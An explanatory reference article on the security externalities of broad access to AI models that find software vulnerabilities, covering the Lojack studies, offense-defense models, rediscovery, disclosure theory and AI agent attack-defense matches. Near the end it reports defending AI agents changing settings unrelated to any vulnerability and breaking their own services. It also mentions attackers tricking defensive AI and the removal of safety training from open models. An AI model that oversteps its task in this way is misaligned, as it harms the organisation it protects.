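# Positive security externalities of broad access to AI

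## How can one person's access to AI make other people safer?

A positive security externality is protection that one party's use of a tool gives to people who neither paid for the tool nor use it. The term comes from economics, where an externality is an activity's cost or benefit to a third party. Factory smoke is the usual negative example, because the neighbors breathe it and neither the factory nor its customers pay for the damage. A sprinkler in one apartment is a positive example, because a fire it puts out cannot spread upstairs.

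Current AI models can find flaws in software and write code that fixes or exploits them. Broad access means that anyone can use such a model, through a public service or by downloading it. The security argument for broad access is that many of the people who use the model to find and fix flaws will also protect strangers. But criminals and hostile governments get the same model. Most of the evidence on which effect is larger comes from software security.

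### Flaws and fixes

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner forbids, such as hand over customer records. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people responsible for fixing the software do not yet know about. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* as an attack through such a flaw. Once the flaw becomes public, it is called an "n-day" (TechTarget, *zero-day (computer)*). Attackers can still use an n-day against any machine that lacks the patch.

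The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program catalogs publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each gets an identifier and a published description, called a CVE record, so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw, according to the program's *Terminology*. When many products are vulnerable because they share the same code, the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) allow only one identifier for all of them. A count of CVE records is therefore a poor guide to how many people a set of patches protects, because a flaw in code used by ten thousand products counts the same as a flaw in a program with forty users.

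### One volunteer, five thousand firms

In a hypothetical case, 5,000 firms use a free software library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own products) to open image files. A volunteer asks a public AI model to check the library's code. The model flags a spot where an oversized image makes the program write past the end of its allotted memory, which would let an attacker run commands on the machine. The volunteer confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the library's maintainers. They release a patch, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw at any firm that installs it. This also makes the firms' customers safer, though most of them have never heard of the library.

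Suppose a volunteer spends $2,000 in time and fees to find a flaw in software that 5,000 firms use, including the volunteer's own small web shop. The flaw would have cost each firm $100 in expected losses. Leaving aside the cost of writing and installing the patch, the search is worth $500,000 to the firms together but only $100 to the volunteer, so a volunteer who counted only private gain would not do it.

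The volunteer cannot easily charge the other firms either. The patch is free to all, and one firm's use of it doesn't limit another's, so each firm does best by waiting for someone else to pay. Economists call this free riding, and it is why markets supply too little of this work. Some still gets done, because a bank that stood to lose $50,000 from the flaw would pay for the whole search, and everyone else would benefit for free. Software makers also pay bounties for reported flaws, and some people search out of curiosity or for reputation.

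Access to a capable model makes the volunteer's search cheaper. If the cost falls from $2,000 to $80, the volunteer has a selfish reason to look, and so do many others who lacked the skill before. Attackers get the same savings, but a thief keeps the proceeds of an exploit, while the volunteer gives away nearly all the value of a patch, so they may not put in equal effort even with equal access.

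### What car thieves showed

Economists measured this kind of externality in car theft in the 1990s. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing visible on the car shows that it has one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, recognized that this secrecy separates the buyer's benefit from everyone else's. If thieves cannot tell which cars have the tracker, buying one does not change the buyer's own chance of theft, and any fall in thefts across the city benefits other people.

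The Lojack tracker went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. It launched in one market at a time because each launch needed the cooperation of the local police, so Ayres and Levitt could compare cities that had the tracker with cities that didn't yet. They used data for 1981 to 1994 on 57 cities of more than 250,000 people, including each city's economy, policing and age structure, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides on the study.

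The National Bureau of Economic Research, which had published the underlying working paper, reports in *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) that car theft fell sharply where the tracker was available, with no appreciable change in other crimes. In central cities, three trackers prevented about one theft a year. An ordinary theft cost roughly $4,000, so each tracker saved owners and insurers about $1,300 a year. In high-crime areas, the social benefit of one more tracker was fifteen times its social cost. The people who installed trackers got less than 10 percent of the total benefit, and the market supplied far too few.

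These effects are large for a device that only about 2 percent of a city's cars carried five years after its launch there, probably because a few professionals steal most of the cars. In an example from the Notre Dame slides, 3 percent of cars have the tracker, so a shop that strips 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 percent chance of taking in at least one car with a tracker (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). At 100 cars a year, the chance is 95 percent. In Los Angeles alone, the signals led to the breakup of 53 such shops.

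The direction of the result seems more reliable than the estimated factor of fifteen. Boston's car theft rate fell by half after Lojack arrived, but other factors were also reducing thefts in those years. Car theft in New York peaked in 1990, four years before Lojack went on sale there. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) attributes the long national fall to engine immobilizers, which manufacturers began fitting to high-risk models in the late 1980s. Because this change was nationwide, its effect should mostly cancel out in a comparison between cities, unless immobilizers spread faster where Lojack was on sale.

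Ian Ayres later questioned one of the study's assumptions in a blog post, *freakonomics of car theft* (2007). It describes a ride with the New Haven police that ended at the house of a car owner's cousin. The two had staged a theft for the insurance money, unaware that the second-hand car had a tracker. Ayres guessed that owners who know about their tracker stage fewer thefts. If so, tracked cars are reported stolen less often than others, and part of the measured benefit is not an externality. This cannot explain much of the benefit. Only 2 percent of cars had trackers, so even if none of those were ever stolen, citywide thefts would fall by only about 2 percent.

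### Protection that moves the attacker next door

The result depends on thieves not knowing which cars to avoid. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, describe the opposite case, a burglar alarm with a sign on the house. If a burglar picks one of ten houses at random, each has a one-in-ten risk. If one house has a visible alarm and the burglar avoids it, the risk to each of the other nine rises to one in nine. The alarm shifts its owner's risk to the neighbors without preventing a burglary.

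In Mexico, Lojack shifted some thefts to other states. Ford installed it in certain new models, but only in some states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that theft risk for those cars fell by 48 percent, and that 18 percent of the reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states without the tracker. The size of this shift is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that thieves replaced most of the averted thefts with thefts in neighboring states.

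Software has both kinds of protection. A firm that buys better monitoring for its own network may only send a ransomware gang to a less protected target. A patch to a shared library fixes the same flaw for everyone who installs it, so only firms that have not updated remain exposed to that flaw. Attackers can still look for a different flaw, so some displacement remains possible. Farrell expects displacement in car theft to shrink as cars without immobilizers become rare and thieves have to search longer for one. Displacement in software attacks should shrink similarly if the next usable flaw is hard to find, but hardly at all if it is easy to find.

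### When my safety depends on your precautions

The volunteer's problem is that the benefit goes to others. Kunreuther and Heal identify a separate reason for too little protection: other people's carelessness can make one's own precautions not worth buying. Their main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that does not screen has a probability p = 0.2 of a disaster from a bag it checked in itself. There is also a probability q = 0.1 that a dangerous bag from an unscreened partner blows up on its plane. A disaster costs L = 1,000 and screening costs c = 185. (The probabilities are absurdly high for real flights and serve only to keep the sums simple.) The expected costs, first airline's before second's, are:

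| | Second airline screens | Second airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First airline screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **First airline does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If its partner screens, an airline will screen too, because screening costs 185 and the expected cost of not screening is 200. It won't screen if its partner doesn't, because its expected cost would then be 285 with screening and 280 without. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen or for neither to, but each airline's expected cost is 95 higher when neither does. Both outcomes are stable whenever c lies between pL(1 − q) and pL, which are 180 and 200 here.

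The problem is worse in computer networks, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb goes off once. In Kunreuther and Heal's network version, an owner would pay at most pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ for protection if none of the other n − 1 machines had any. With the same numbers, that maximum is 180 for two machines, about 77 for ten, and about 1 for fifty.

Cheaper protection can therefore do more good than the saving alone suggests. Suppose AI tools cut the cost of protection in the two-party case from 185 to 175. Each party now protects itself whatever the other does, so for a pair stuck in the bad outcome, a price cut of 10 lowers each party's cost from 280 to 175. But if attackers use the same tools to spread more easily from one victim to the next, and q rises to 0.15, the lower threshold drops to 170 and the bad outcome is possible again. Researchers use formal models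 of attack and defense to study which effect is larger.

Finding flaws in shared code is more like vaccination, which Kunreuther and Heal also discuss, than like screening bags. The more people around me are vaccinated, the less I gain from getting the shot myself. Similarly, if I expect someone else to find the library's flaw, I gain less from looking for it. So when many people have access to a good model, each may leave dull but important code for the others to check.

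### Who gets to use the model

Developers can provide access to a model in roughly four ways. They can keep it for internal use. They can give it to vetted users, such as selected security firms and the maintainers of important software. They can run it as a public service, where anyone may send requests but the model stays on the developer's machines. Or they can publish its weights, the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Developers can also widen access over time.

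A public service and open weights both give broad access, but the developer has less control over open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists what sets open weights apart. Users can customize the model more deeply, including by training away its safety behavior, and can run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot see what they do with it and cannot take it back. Local use lets a hospital or bank check confidential code without sending it to another company, but it also means that nobody can cut off an attacker's access. The developer's control over a public service is also incomplete, because a request to find vulnerabilities looks much the same whether it comes from the owner of the code or from a thief.

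### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues also introduced, for open models, the test needed to answer this question. They ask how much marginal risk an open model creates, meaning risk beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. The same group first proposed the idea in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University. Their procedure has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst next presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

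Kapoor and colleagues say plainly that this is not a complete method for release decisions, since it neither weighs benefits against risks nor counts what society loses when a developer holds a model back. The net effect of broad access needs both sides, with the same test applied to each:

Net effect = (P_broad − P_narrow) − (H_broad − H_narrow)

P is the harm that defenders prevent with the model, and H is the harm that attackers do with whatever tools they have, each under broad or narrower access. Suppose that in one year of broad access, defenders prevent $100 million of losses and attackers cause $40 million. If only vetted defenders had had the model, they would have prevented $70 million, and attackers with older tools would have caused $25 million. Broad access therefore prevents an extra $30 million of losses and causes an extra $15 million, for a net gain of $15 million. Simply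 subtracting $40 million from $100 million would give a gain of $60 million, but that includes protection and harm that would have occurred anyway.

Broad access often affects only when a flaw is found or when attackers get a capable model. If a vetted team would have found the library's flaw three months after the volunteer did, broad access added three months of protection. It also added three months of attacks if attackers would otherwise have had to wait that long to download an equally good model from another developer.

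The answer also depends on which narrower form of access is used for comparison. Releasing a model's weights openly might make people safer than limiting the model to internal use, but less safe than offering it as a public service with decent monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues add that a restricted release deserves the same scrutiny, because its safeguards can fail too.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Its preliminary judgment was that open models added little risk through automated vulnerability detection, and it reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with it. That judgment concerned far weaker models than today's, and it explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between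 attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

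## When does giving both sides the same tool favor the defender?

Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not greatly change the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. It shows that the balance can shift simply because both sides do more, even if they always have exactly the same tools.

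One of their examples is a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so the defender gets little for the money. Doubling the budget closes the gap, and the full wall is worth much more than twice as much as the half. The amount an attacker needs for each dollar of defense therefore depends on how much the defender is already spending, so a single ratio, such as three to one, is misleading.

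### More searching by both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days. In their model, a system has N vulnerabilities, attackers put in effort A and defenders put in effort D. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. An attacker gets a zero-day by finding a vulnerability that the defenders have missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

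The first term is the number of vulnerabilities attackers find, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the share that defenders miss. The model assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that no new vulnerabilities appear during the search, and that each unit of a side's effort finds the same number of vulnerabilities until none remain.

In a system with ten vulnerabilities where both sides put in equal effort, attackers expect 0.9 zero-days at one unit of effort each, 2.5 at five units, 0.9 at nine and none at ten. When both sides search a little, they mostly find different vulnerabilities, so more searching gives attackers more that defenders have missed. Once defenders have found nearly everything, extra effort by attackers mostly turns up vulnerabilities that defenders already know. By the same formula, an attacker needs 2 units of effort to expect one zero-day against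 a defender who uses 5, but 10 units against a defender who uses 9.

This pattern of attackers gaining first and defenders later is not universal. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce it:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
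- The attack as a whole achieves something if it gets through anywhere, and nothing if it gets through nowhere.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and interceptors work 80 percent of the time, two missiles out of ten get through, or four out of twenty, so doubling both arsenals doubles the damage. The ship also can't fill the air around it with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

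For automated vulnerability discovery, Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool as if both sides had invested more. All else equal, they expect this to help attackers up to some point and defenders after it. But highly optimized tools might also lead both sides to the same vulnerabilities more often than human searches do, which would help defenders from the start. They therefore call the short-run effect ambiguous. They are more confident that better tools will help defenders in the long run, provided defenders can find a large majority of their vulnerabilities faster than programmers add new ones.

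Their model counts only zero-days, so a vulnerability drops out of the count as soon as a defender finds it, even if no one has fixed it. Attackers can still exploit it until then, so the first of the four conditions holds only if the vulnerabilities defenders find get fixed.

### Adding the fix

The following model adds that step. It is a simplified illustration made for this reference, not a published result. A program has n vulnerabilities, and attackers and defenders each find a share p of them independently. Of the vulnerabilities that defenders find, a share f has a patch that users install before attackers strike. Attackers find n·p vulnerabilities. Defenders have found a share p of those too, and have closed a share f·p in time. This leaves attackers with

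n·p·(1 − f·p)

With n = 100, the number of usable vulnerabilities is:

| Share each side finds (p) | All finds fixed in time (f = 1) | Half fixed in time (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

The middle column rises and then falls, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The right-hand column only rises, because when half the fixes arrive too late, a tool that finds nearly every flaw leaves the people running the software worse off.

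If a new tool moves both sides from p₀ to p₁, the number of usable vulnerabilities falls only if p₁(1 − f·p₁) is less than p₀(1 − f·p₀). That simplifies to

f·(p₀ + p₁) > 1

Going from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore makes users safer only if f is above about 0.91. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 requires f above only about 0.71, because at 0.5 attackers have already made much of their early gain. Since p₀ + p₁ can't exceed 2, no improvement in the tool reduces exposure if f is 0.5 or less. f is a stricter measure than the remediation rate, which is the share of reported vulnerabilities that have a patch, whether or not users have installed it.

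The same tool may also help one side more than the other. If attackers find a share a of the n vulnerabilities and defenders find a share d, attackers can use n·a·(1 − f·d). Suppose n is 100, f is 0.8 and both sides start at 0.2, which leaves 16.8 usable vulnerabilities. If the tool takes both sides to 0.9, the number rises to 25.2. If defenders reach 0.9 but attackers only 0.5, it is 14. If attackers reach 0.9 but defenders only 0.5, it is 54. A modest difference in skill or effort can therefore matter more than the tool itself, so laboratory comparisons of the two sides are useful.

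### More than one round

The formula describes a single search of a fixed body of code. Real searches go on for years, and this changes the answer a good deal. Suppose both sides search again and again, attackers remember what they found earlier, and every open vulnerability has the same chance of being closed in each round. With f = 0.5, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers know and can still use develops like this:

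| Share each side finds per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 29.2 | 35.6 |
| 0.9 | 49.5 | 29.9 | 16.6 |

Compared with the weaker tool, the better tool leaves users much worse off in the first round, about equally well off in the second, and much better off in the third. It uses up the stock of vulnerabilities, while the weaker tool leaves many for attackers to exploit. This result depends on chance determining which machines are fixed late. If half the machines belong to owners who never install fixes, further rounds do not help those owners.

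If new code adds ten vulnerabilities per round and f is still 0.5, the number that attackers can use settles at about 64 when each side finds 20% of vulnerabilities per round, and at about 12 when each finds 90%. The better tool therefore still leaves attackers with fewer vulnerabilities to use, unless people also use it to write flawed software 5.5 times as fast. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, raises the possibility that AI could speed up software development and so give attackers more targets.

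Developers can also run the tool before release. If they fix everything it finds, attackers and defenders search only the remaining n·(1 − p) vulnerabilities. With f = 0.5 and one round of searching after release, attackers can use 14.4 vulnerabilities at p = 0.2 and about 5 at p = 0.9. The better tool helps immediately, even though half the later fixes come too late, because vulnerabilities removed before release never need a patch. Searching before release does not help code already in use.

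### Do two searchers find the same things?

All of these figures assume independent searches. At the other extreme, both sides find exactly the same vulnerabilities, and attackers can use n·p·(1 − f). This is never worse for users than independent searching and is often far better. With f = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for example, full overlap leaves 4.5 usable vulnerabilities, while independent searching leaves about 13. But under full overlap, any improvement in the tool raises the number slightly unless f is exactly 1, because attackers also find every extra vulnerability that defenders find. With f = 0.95, raising p from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the number from 1 to 4.5.

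So it matters how often two parties independently find the same vulnerability, which security researchers call rediscovery. They have argued about it since 2004, when Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questioned whether well-meaning people should look for vulnerabilities at all. A researcher who reports a vulnerability prompts a patch, and any attacker can use the patch to find the vulnerability while many machines are still open to it. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker later finds the same vulnerability.

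Rescorla wrote this as an inequality. Let C_pub be the losses from attacks after disclosure, C_priv the losses from secret attacks before it, and p_r the probability of rediscovery. Disclosure reduces expected losses only if

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, the chance of rediscovery, p_r, has to be above 80 percent for disclosure to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought secret attacks probably did less damage than public ones, since few people know about the vulnerability at that stage and someone would soon notice large-scale use. The calculation also assumes that every rediscoverer is an attacker, which favors disclosure.

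Rescorla then looked for signs that searching was using up the supply of vulnerabilities. The rate of discovery showed no clear decline in data on four operating systems. Across a larger set of vulnerabilities, the more optimistic of two fitted curves gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. If the supply is that large and people find vulnerabilities at random, two people will rarely find the same one.

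Thor Lancelot Simon disputed the assumption that bugs are found at random in an email thread that shared its title with Rescorla's paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla 2004). He said that in his experience other people were quite likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment took it up in 2005 in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. The database behind Rescorla's estimates had dates that could be off by months, left out many vulnerabilities and didn't account for how many people were searching. Using cleaner data on one release of OpenBSD, a free operating system, Ozment found two models that fit, and both implied that the pool of vulnerabilities was shrinking. Microsoft's patch announcements also showed that different people often found the same vulnerability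 within a fairly short time.

Ozment did not consider either result conclusive. *Milk or Wine*, a larger study he published with Stuart Schechter in 2006, found that the depletion began later and went more slowly than the first paper had estimated, though reports of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD's old code declined. I think this exchange shows that searching can improve a stable program over several years, but not that any particular search is worth the effort.

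Two studies in 2017 estimated rediscovery rates, or how often separate people find the same vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. It estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent finders within a year. The difference in samples helps explain the gap. *Taking Stock* counted duplicates among people searching the same popular products, while the RAND collection came from skilled exploit developers who had good reason to look where others didn't. The RAND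 figure therefore seems closer to how often defenders find a vulnerability that a serious attacker is hiding.

A small extension of the illustrative model shows why these rates matter. Let r be the probability that attackers would have found a given vulnerability anyway. A defender's find helps when attackers would have had the vulnerability and the fix arrives in time, which has probability r·f. It hurts when attackers would not have had it and the fix arrives late, with probability (1 − r)·(1 − f). The help is more likely than the harm if

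f + r > 1

If outsiders rediscover 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year (r = 0.057), defenders need to get 94 percent of fixes installed in time. At r = 0.2, they need 80 percent. These requirements are too pessimistic because attackers ignore many published vulnerabilities, and the calculation counts all of them as used. It also includes only one year of rediscovery. At a constant 5.7 percent a year, outsiders find about a third of a stockpile in seven years, which lowers the requirement to about 66 percent.

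Both 2017 studies measured human searchers. If a thousand people use the same model to search the same image library for vulnerabilities, I expect their findings to overlap far more than either study reported, and keeping a vulnerability secret would gain very little. Overlap could stay low in obscure code that only an attacker bothers to check.

### When does telling everyone help?

Rescorla's tradeoff belongs to a more general dispute about secrecy. Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out in 2004 when each is right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of the article, describes a two-by-two matrix. One side is how much disclosure helps attackers and the other is how much it helps defenders:

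| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing a map of a minefield belongs in the military cell because it shows the enemy where to walk and gives the army that laid the mines no new information. Publishing a program's code belongs in the open-source cell if attackers could have found its weak points anyway and outside programmers help to fix them.

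Swire attributes the difference to repetition. A hidden trap works well against the first attacker but poorly against one who can easily come back a thousand times. Anyone can buy a copy of mass-market software and attack it at home all year, so its secrets don't last. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire also thought that advocates of openness relied on three assumptions that often fail: that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it improves the design of defenses, and that it spreads those defenses to other people, which is f in different words.

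The security writer Adam Shostack liked the model but doubted that anyone could fill in its values. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, pointed out that defenders are bad at estimating how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that guessing too low leads to bad decisions. It is also hard to see how well information travels in the criminal underground. If it travels well, attackers already know what a public notice would tell them. Swire replied in the comments that an attacker may need only adequate information, not complete information, because repeated attempts can supply the rest. He added that this would be another reason to disclose.

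*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on vulnerabilities that received full disclosure with attacks on those that received limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, although the total volume of attacks did not change. This contradicts the first open-source assumption, at least when full details are released to everyone at once.

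Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked the same question about AI research. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. Critics of that decision borrowed from computer security, arguing that bad actors would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that obscurity doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe asked what makes those arguments true for software vulnerabilities, and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

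Publication helps attackers less if they can't use the knowledge, or if they would have obtained it anyway by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is published. A paper with a new idea mainly helps strong groups that nearly had the idea themselves, code helps weaker groups, and trained weights help those who could not afford the training.

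Defenders also benefit only from knowledge that is new to them and that they can use. How much they benefit further depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system by hand in every affected building. Software vulnerabilities are usually much easier to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the vulnerability entirely, and many programs update themselves over the internet.

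Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software vulnerabilities does. Their main reason was that AI often exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which can't be patched. This objection largely doesn't apply to a model that finds software vulnerabilities, because software can be patched.

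Someone who finds one vulnerability can warn the vendor and wait for a patch before telling the world. A company that releases a vulnerability-finding model is in effect disclosing every vulnerability the model can find, and it can't warn the vendors unless somebody has already run the model on their code. The model may also let people who could never have written an exploit from a technical description get one by asking. Defenders who couldn't have used a research paper, such as a volunteer with forty users or a dentist's office with one part-time technician, gain too, and there are many more of them than such attackers.

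### The rest of the attack

Finding a vulnerability is only one part of breaking into a network and doing damage there. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments from earlier literature for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, along with 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict. Lohn then considered how AI would change each of them and identified 44 expected effects, but did not conclude that either side would benefit more overall. Counting the effects on each side wouldn't settle the question, because one strong effect can outweigh ten weak ones.

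The most familiar argument that attackers have the advantage is that a defender must secure everything while an attacker needs only one way in. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats this as the attacker's historical advantage. The best reply is that one way in is rarely enough. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, install software without setting off the antivirus, and move data without looking suspicious, and a mistake at any step can end the attack. If a system has five layers of defense that each catch 30 percent of intruders, a single attempt succeeds 17 percent of the time. But AI makes it easier to make many attempts, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 84 percent. Defenders can use AI too, and if it raises each layer's catch rate to 50 percent, that chance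 falls to 27 percent. Failed attempts also leave traces, which Lohn notes can lead defenders back to the attacker's own machines.

CNAS adds a newer version of the same argument, based on computing costs. Older automated security tools were cheap to run, but the strongest AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computation for each task. A defender may not be able to afford the best model across a whole network, while an attacker can spend its entire budget on one part of it. This is a serious concern for a company's private code and configuration, but much less so for shared code, because defenders can split the bill. If 5,000 firms use a library, a $10,000 search of it comes to $2 per firm. An attacker who wants to search it as thoroughly must pay the full $10,000 or split the bill with others, and what they find is worth less the more people know it. Lohn points out another disadvantage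 for attackers inside a network. Defenders can analyze a gigabyte of their own software on any computer, but an intruder has to do it on the victim's machines or send the data out, and may get caught either way.

AI could also favor attackers by making attacks faster. Sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and CNAS gives this as one reason cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. AI systems that run an entire attack without human help would remove that limit. But Lohn observes that a campaign is only as fast as its slowest step, and that defenders control some of the steps. They can lock an account after a few wrong passwords, or hold a large file transfer until a person approves it. Such delays annoy employees and reduce productivity somewhat. They also help less against attackers who target many firms and don't care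 which one they breach first.

CNAS expects unreliable AI to favor attackers, especially those who tolerate collateral damage. An automated defender that wipes the wrong server harms the organization it is protecting, while a criminal whose software makes the same mistake may not care. Errors also hurt attackers, since a clumsy intrusion is easier to spot and a government that causes more damage than it intended may face retaliation. I still find the argument fairly convincing for criminals. It should weaken as models become more reliable, but an attacker can also try to trick a defensive AI into doing damage. According to Lohn, greater capability has not so far made models harder to trick.

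The strongest argument for defenders may be that they choose the software, connections and permissions on the systems being attacked. Large companies with expert teams already do this well, and Lohn suggests that expert-level AI could bring everyone else up to their standard. Small organizations might even become harder targets than large ones because they have less to attack. The usual objection is that the best attackers eventually get into any target, but this is true only while many undiscovered ways in remain. The disagreement therefore comes back to whether defenders can find and close them until few are left. Defenders can also avoid some of that search by using software with a mathematical proof of security, though attackers can still target the proof's assumptions, such as reliable hardware.

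Several other asymmetries on Lohn's list have replies that are about as good as the claims:

| Claim | Best reply |
|---|---|
| There are more defenders than attackers, and they share what they learn. | AI lowers the skill needed to attack, and some flaws, notably in hardware, are hard to fix even when everyone knows about them. |
| Defenders can watch everything on their own networks. | They get more alerts than they can read, and patient attackers sometimes know a network better than its owners do. AI that can sort the alerts would help defenders here. |
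| Defenders can limit the damage with backups and manual controls. | Organizations that hand work over to AI may lose the manual controls, or the people who can operate them. |
| Attackers risk arrest or retaliation. | This did not stop the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, and many criminals live in countries that protect them. |
| Attackers choose whom to strike and when. | Defenders choose what to connect to the internet in the first place, and can prepare before they connect it. |
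| Defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep services running. | Automatic updates avoid some of the delay, though an update that breaks a hospital's system is a reason for caution. |

CNAS judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, mainly by letting them do more and respond in real time. That judgment predates the models of 2026. In the executive summary of its report on the same analysis as Lohn's, CSET says that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, but only if AI reliably performs the tasks that now overwhelm defenders and if defenders keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities and attack methods.

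## Given the same model, which side gets more out of it?

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared attack and defense by the same model in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial platform where people practice hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with vulnerabilities in them. Each team used one AI agent to protect its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

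The two jobs did not start from the same position. A defending agent could log in to its machine with full administrator rights, while an attacking agent got only the opponent's network address. This is realistic, since owners do control their own machines, and it is one reason to expect defenders to do better. The results for the 46 team entries were:

| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
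| Defending agent found a vulnerability | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defending agent patched at least one | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched at least one and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched something almost twice as often as attackers broke in. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance about 2 percent of the time. But the comparison favors defenders, because patching one vulnerability counts as a success even if three others stay open. It also doesn't account for whether the machine still worked afterwards, and a web shop taken offline by a bad patch loses sales just as it would in an attack.

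Defenders lost their lead once they also had to keep services running. Neither of their rates, 23.9 and 15.2 percent, differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent, but this doesn't show that the two sides are equal. For the strictest measure, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point lead for defenders to a 29.7-point lead for attackers, so the data are also consistent with a large advantage for attackers.

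The defenders probably caused much of the lost uptime themselves. Their agents often changed settings unrelated to any vulnerability, such as those for remote login. In the published match results, 21 of the 46 machines lost uptime, and 15 of those 21 had not been broken into. In one match, both teams patched something and nobody broke in, yet one team scored zero out of 200 for keeping its services up.

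The same results give little sign that patching kept attackers out. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something, and into 5 of the other 21. The patches may still have helped. Some attackers may have got in before the patch or through another vulnerability, and machines with obvious flaws were probably easier both to patch and to attack.

The strictest measure has the opposite problem, because it credits the defender when an attacker fails through its own mistakes. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in simulated networks. Its "defense rate" counts every step at which the attacker's action fails for any reason, so the study uses that rate only as supporting evidence and relies mainly on how often the attacker reaches its final goal.

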